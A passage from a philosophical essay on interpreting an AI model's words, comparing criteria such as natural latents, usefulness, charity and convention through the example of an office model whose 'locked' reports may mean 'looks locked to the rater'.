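- Each person's latent variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Once its value is known, learning one observation gives no further information about the other.

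They call the second condition mediation. If Λ is the latent variable, it says that

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent variable satisfies a further condition, redundancy, if someone could work out its value from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. Measuring either of two well-separated regions gives nearly the same temperature (redundancy), and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the exact positions of the molecules in one region from those in the other (mediation).

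Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can compute her latent variable from any that Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable has to contain everything the two observations share, or they would still be dependent once its value was known. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, the observations share its value, so Bob's variable determines it. The proof of the converse uses the fact that Bob could choose either observation, X₁ or X₂, as his latent variable. If Alice can compute hers in both cases, each observation alone determines it, which is what redundancy requires.

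Let X₁ be the lock's record and let X₂ be what happens when an inspector tries the handle. Suppose each always reveals whether the door is locked, and their other details, such as the time on the record and the force of the push, are unrelated. Then whether the door is locked is a natural latent. Whether it looks locked to the rater is not, because neither the record nor the handle reveals that a frozen picture shows a locked door.

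Now let X₁ be the picture on the rater's screen and X₂ the rater's written note about how the door looks. Whether the door looks locked is then a natural latent, but whether it is locked is not. The theorem therefore favours "locked" only if we have a reason to choose the record and the handle as X₁ and X₂. One possible reason is that we want words to help us predict observations far apart in space or time, and Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as far apart in this way.

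Real locks and records sometimes fail, but the theorem still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy are slightly imperfect. In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

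The theorem can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ even slightly. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are very close but their natural latents do not contain approximately the same information. This limitation is serious because a person and a language model will never make exactly the same predictions. A good translation between their concepts may still exist, but an interpreter would have to test it.

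Natural latents also don't always exist. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that searches medical, weather and crime records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure, and no English word or phrase matches it. People could call the factor "gloobish", but if they define the word as "whatever makes the system's red light flash", they have learned very little. Cappelen and Dever would prefer people to adopt the system's own meaning by deferring to it, as non-experts defer to experts on the meaning of "elm", but are not sure that this kind of deference would work with a machine.

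Stability can't distinguish an interpretation about the door from one about the doormat. "The door is locked" is true in the same situations on both interpretations, so both correspond to the same variable. A theorem about which variables Alice and Bob can translate doesn't determine which object that variable is about.

### Usefulness

Dennett judged an interpretation by how well it helps us explain and predict behaviour. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, he held that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. We can treat an alarm clock as a physical object or as something designed to ring at a set time, and saying that it wants to wake us adds nothing to our predictions.

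Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some AI agents meet this standard. In a simulated town called Smallville, each character combined a language model with a file of memories and goals. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. An observer who didn't mention the party would struggle to explain what these conversations had in common.

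Usefulness favours different interpretations for different purposes. An engineer who wants to predict what the office model will print should assume that it reports how the door looks, because this predicts all 1,000 answers. A manager who wants a record of the model's mistakes should read "locked" in the ordinary way, because the engineer's reading leaves no mistakes to record. Neither has much use for the doormat interpretation, which would require them to convert every report about the mat into one about the door. Their preference is partly a matter of convenience, but that is less of a problem for usefulness than for simplicity, because usefulness explicitly depends on who is interpreting.

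The obvious objection to choosing an interpretation for its usefulness is that a useful interpretation may be wrong, and that a sentence should not change its meaning when a manager passes it to an engineer. Dennett replied that the patterns in a system's behaviour are real, even if no deeper fact decides between two interpretations that predict them equally well. Cappelen and Dever give usefulness a more limited role. They use the purposes that names serve to explain why a name's causal history matters, but on their view the meaning fixed by that history is the same for every reader.

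### "Just more theory"

Lewis explains Putnam's objection to any such criterion by starting with an ordinary way of introducing names. A detective uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The words in the detective's description already have meanings, so those meanings and the facts about the murders determine who Jack is. But if we tried to give every word its meaning this way, by requiring our whole theory of the world to come out true, we would have no words with meanings to start from. Almost any world contains enough things to make almost any theory true on some interpretation, and usually on a great many.

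We might try to exclude the unwanted interpretations by adding a rule, such as "A word refers to what causes people to use it." Putnam replied that this rule is just more theory, another sentence that we can make true by reinterpreting "causes" and "refers." On the doormat interpretation, "causes" applies to the doormat wherever it would ordinarily apply to the door. This makes the rule true under that interpretation, even though the door, not the doormat, led people to use the words.

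Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the rule. The rule requires a word to refer to what actually causes its use, and the doormat fails that requirement. Making a sentence about causes true is not enough. Similarly, an engineer cannot make a weak bridge meet a rule that it must carry 40 tonnes by redefining "carry" on the certificate.

Lewis thought Putnam's objection was persuasive partly because of how debates work. Whenever someone explains how words refer, a sceptic can ask what the words of the explanation refer to. The explanation may be true even if it can never satisfy the sceptic. The objection also appeals to people who think we decide how our words refer, since any such decision would consist of more words or thoughts. Lewis concluded that reference is not entirely up to us. What we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how reference gets settled.

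The exchange shows why asking a language model about its own words has limited value. If an interpreter asks "Does 'door' refer to doors?", the answer "yes" is true on the doormat interpretation too. Training the model on essays about reference would only add more sentences that can be reinterpreted. But if causes or natural classes determine reference, they do so whether or not the model prints a sentence about them.

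Lewis's reply does not show which constraint holds. He was confident that there was one because he could not believe Putnam's conclusion. Someone willing to accept indeterminate reference, as Quine was, will find this reason less convincing. Lewis preferred to include causal links among the descriptions that speakers associate with words, and relied on naturalness to rule out unwanted interpretations.

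### When the criteria disagree

The table compares these five criteria with the three sources of meaning considered earlier: a word's causal history, the conventions of its users, and the function for which training selected an internal state.

| Criterion | "Locked" or "looks locked to the rater"? | Door or doormat? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity, in English | "Locked" | Door |
| Simplicity, in the network | Possibly "looks locked" | Tie |
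| Naturalness | "Locked", unless fit outweighs it | Door |
| Charity, counting the 1,000 answers | "Looks locked" | Tie |
| Charity, judging what was reasonable | Nearly a tie | Tie |
| Stability | Depends on the observations | Tie |
| Usefulness | Depends on the purpose | Door, for convenience |
| Causal history of the word | "Locked" | Door |
| Convention | "Locked" | Door, if people's "door" refers to doors |
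| Selected function of the state | "Looks locked", if only training counts | Door |

Charity and convention support opposite interpretations of "locked". Davidson discussed a similar conflict, in which someone often calls emeralds and other green things "blue". An interpreter could take "blue" to mean green in this person's speech, which would make the statements true, or could give the word its usual meaning and attribute a false belief about the colour of emeralds. Davidson thought nothing in the world made one choice right, provided the interpreter was consistent.

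For the office model, we can go further by looking at more of what it says. Suppose it also accepts 50 general statements about locks, all of them true on the ordinary meaning. They include "Switching off the lights does not unlock a door" and "A locked door stays locked when nobody can see it". If "locked" means "looks locked to the rater", both of these are false, because a door in a dark picture does not look locked. Say that 30 of the 50 are false on this interpretation:

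| Interpretation of "locked" | True answers about the office door | True general statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 992 of 1,000 | 50 of 50 | 1,042 |
| Looks locked to the rater | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20 of 50 | 1,020 |

Charity and convention now support the same interpretation. Limiting the "looks locked" meaning to reports about the office door would make all 1,050 sentences true, but it would give "locked" two meanings. That conflicts with Lewis's principle of generativity, which favours simple and uniform rules. People sometimes introduce special senses, like the hospital's definition of "quiet", but nobody in the office defined "locked" this way or told readers about it.

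Suppose instead that the system could print only "locked" or "unlocked". It could make no general statements, and charity would still favour "looks locked" by 8 answers. Convention would be a better guide to its reports, because an insurer who asked whether the door was locked and was told "locked" could not know that the answer was about a picture on somebody else's screen.

### Declining to choose

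On Quine's view, a translator can still choose a manual because it is short or easy to use, but should not claim that it captures what the speaker really meant. Davidson accepted much of the same indeterminacy but did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared having two ways to describe what someone means to having two temperature scales, which does not make temperature unreal. The choice between these views matters little for the door and the doormat, because both interpretations treat the same reports as true.

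Kripke's sceptical solution describes when we are entitled to say that someone means something, instead of identifying a fact that makes it so. Roughly, we say that someone means addition by "+" if their answers agree with ours often enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson distinguishes denying that any fact about a speaker constitutes meaning something from denying that anyone means anything. The sceptical solution involves only the first denial.

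The office model seems to meet this standard easily, since it agreed with its raters all 1,000 times. But in 8 of those cases both were wrong, and comparing their answers would not reveal the mistakes. The raters belong to a larger community whose members try door handles and correct one another. If the raters checked the door and withdrew those 8 answers, but the model kept its own, they would have less reason to say that the model means the same thing by "locked" as they do.

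Pluralists accept more than one interpretation. Lewis allowed this when the interpretations have a lot in common, and cited Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton did not, and nothing in his use of "mass" favoured one over the other, so the word referred equally to both. A model's word "locked" might be indeterminate in this way when applied to a bolted door whose frame has rotted through, because people have never settled whether such a door is locked.

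Pluralism is riskier when the two readings are "locked" and "looks locked to the rater". The company can reasonably use one reading to judge the model's reports and the other to predict them. But if it tells an insurer how often those reports are true, it has to say which reading it used, because the figure is 99.2% on one and 100% on the other.
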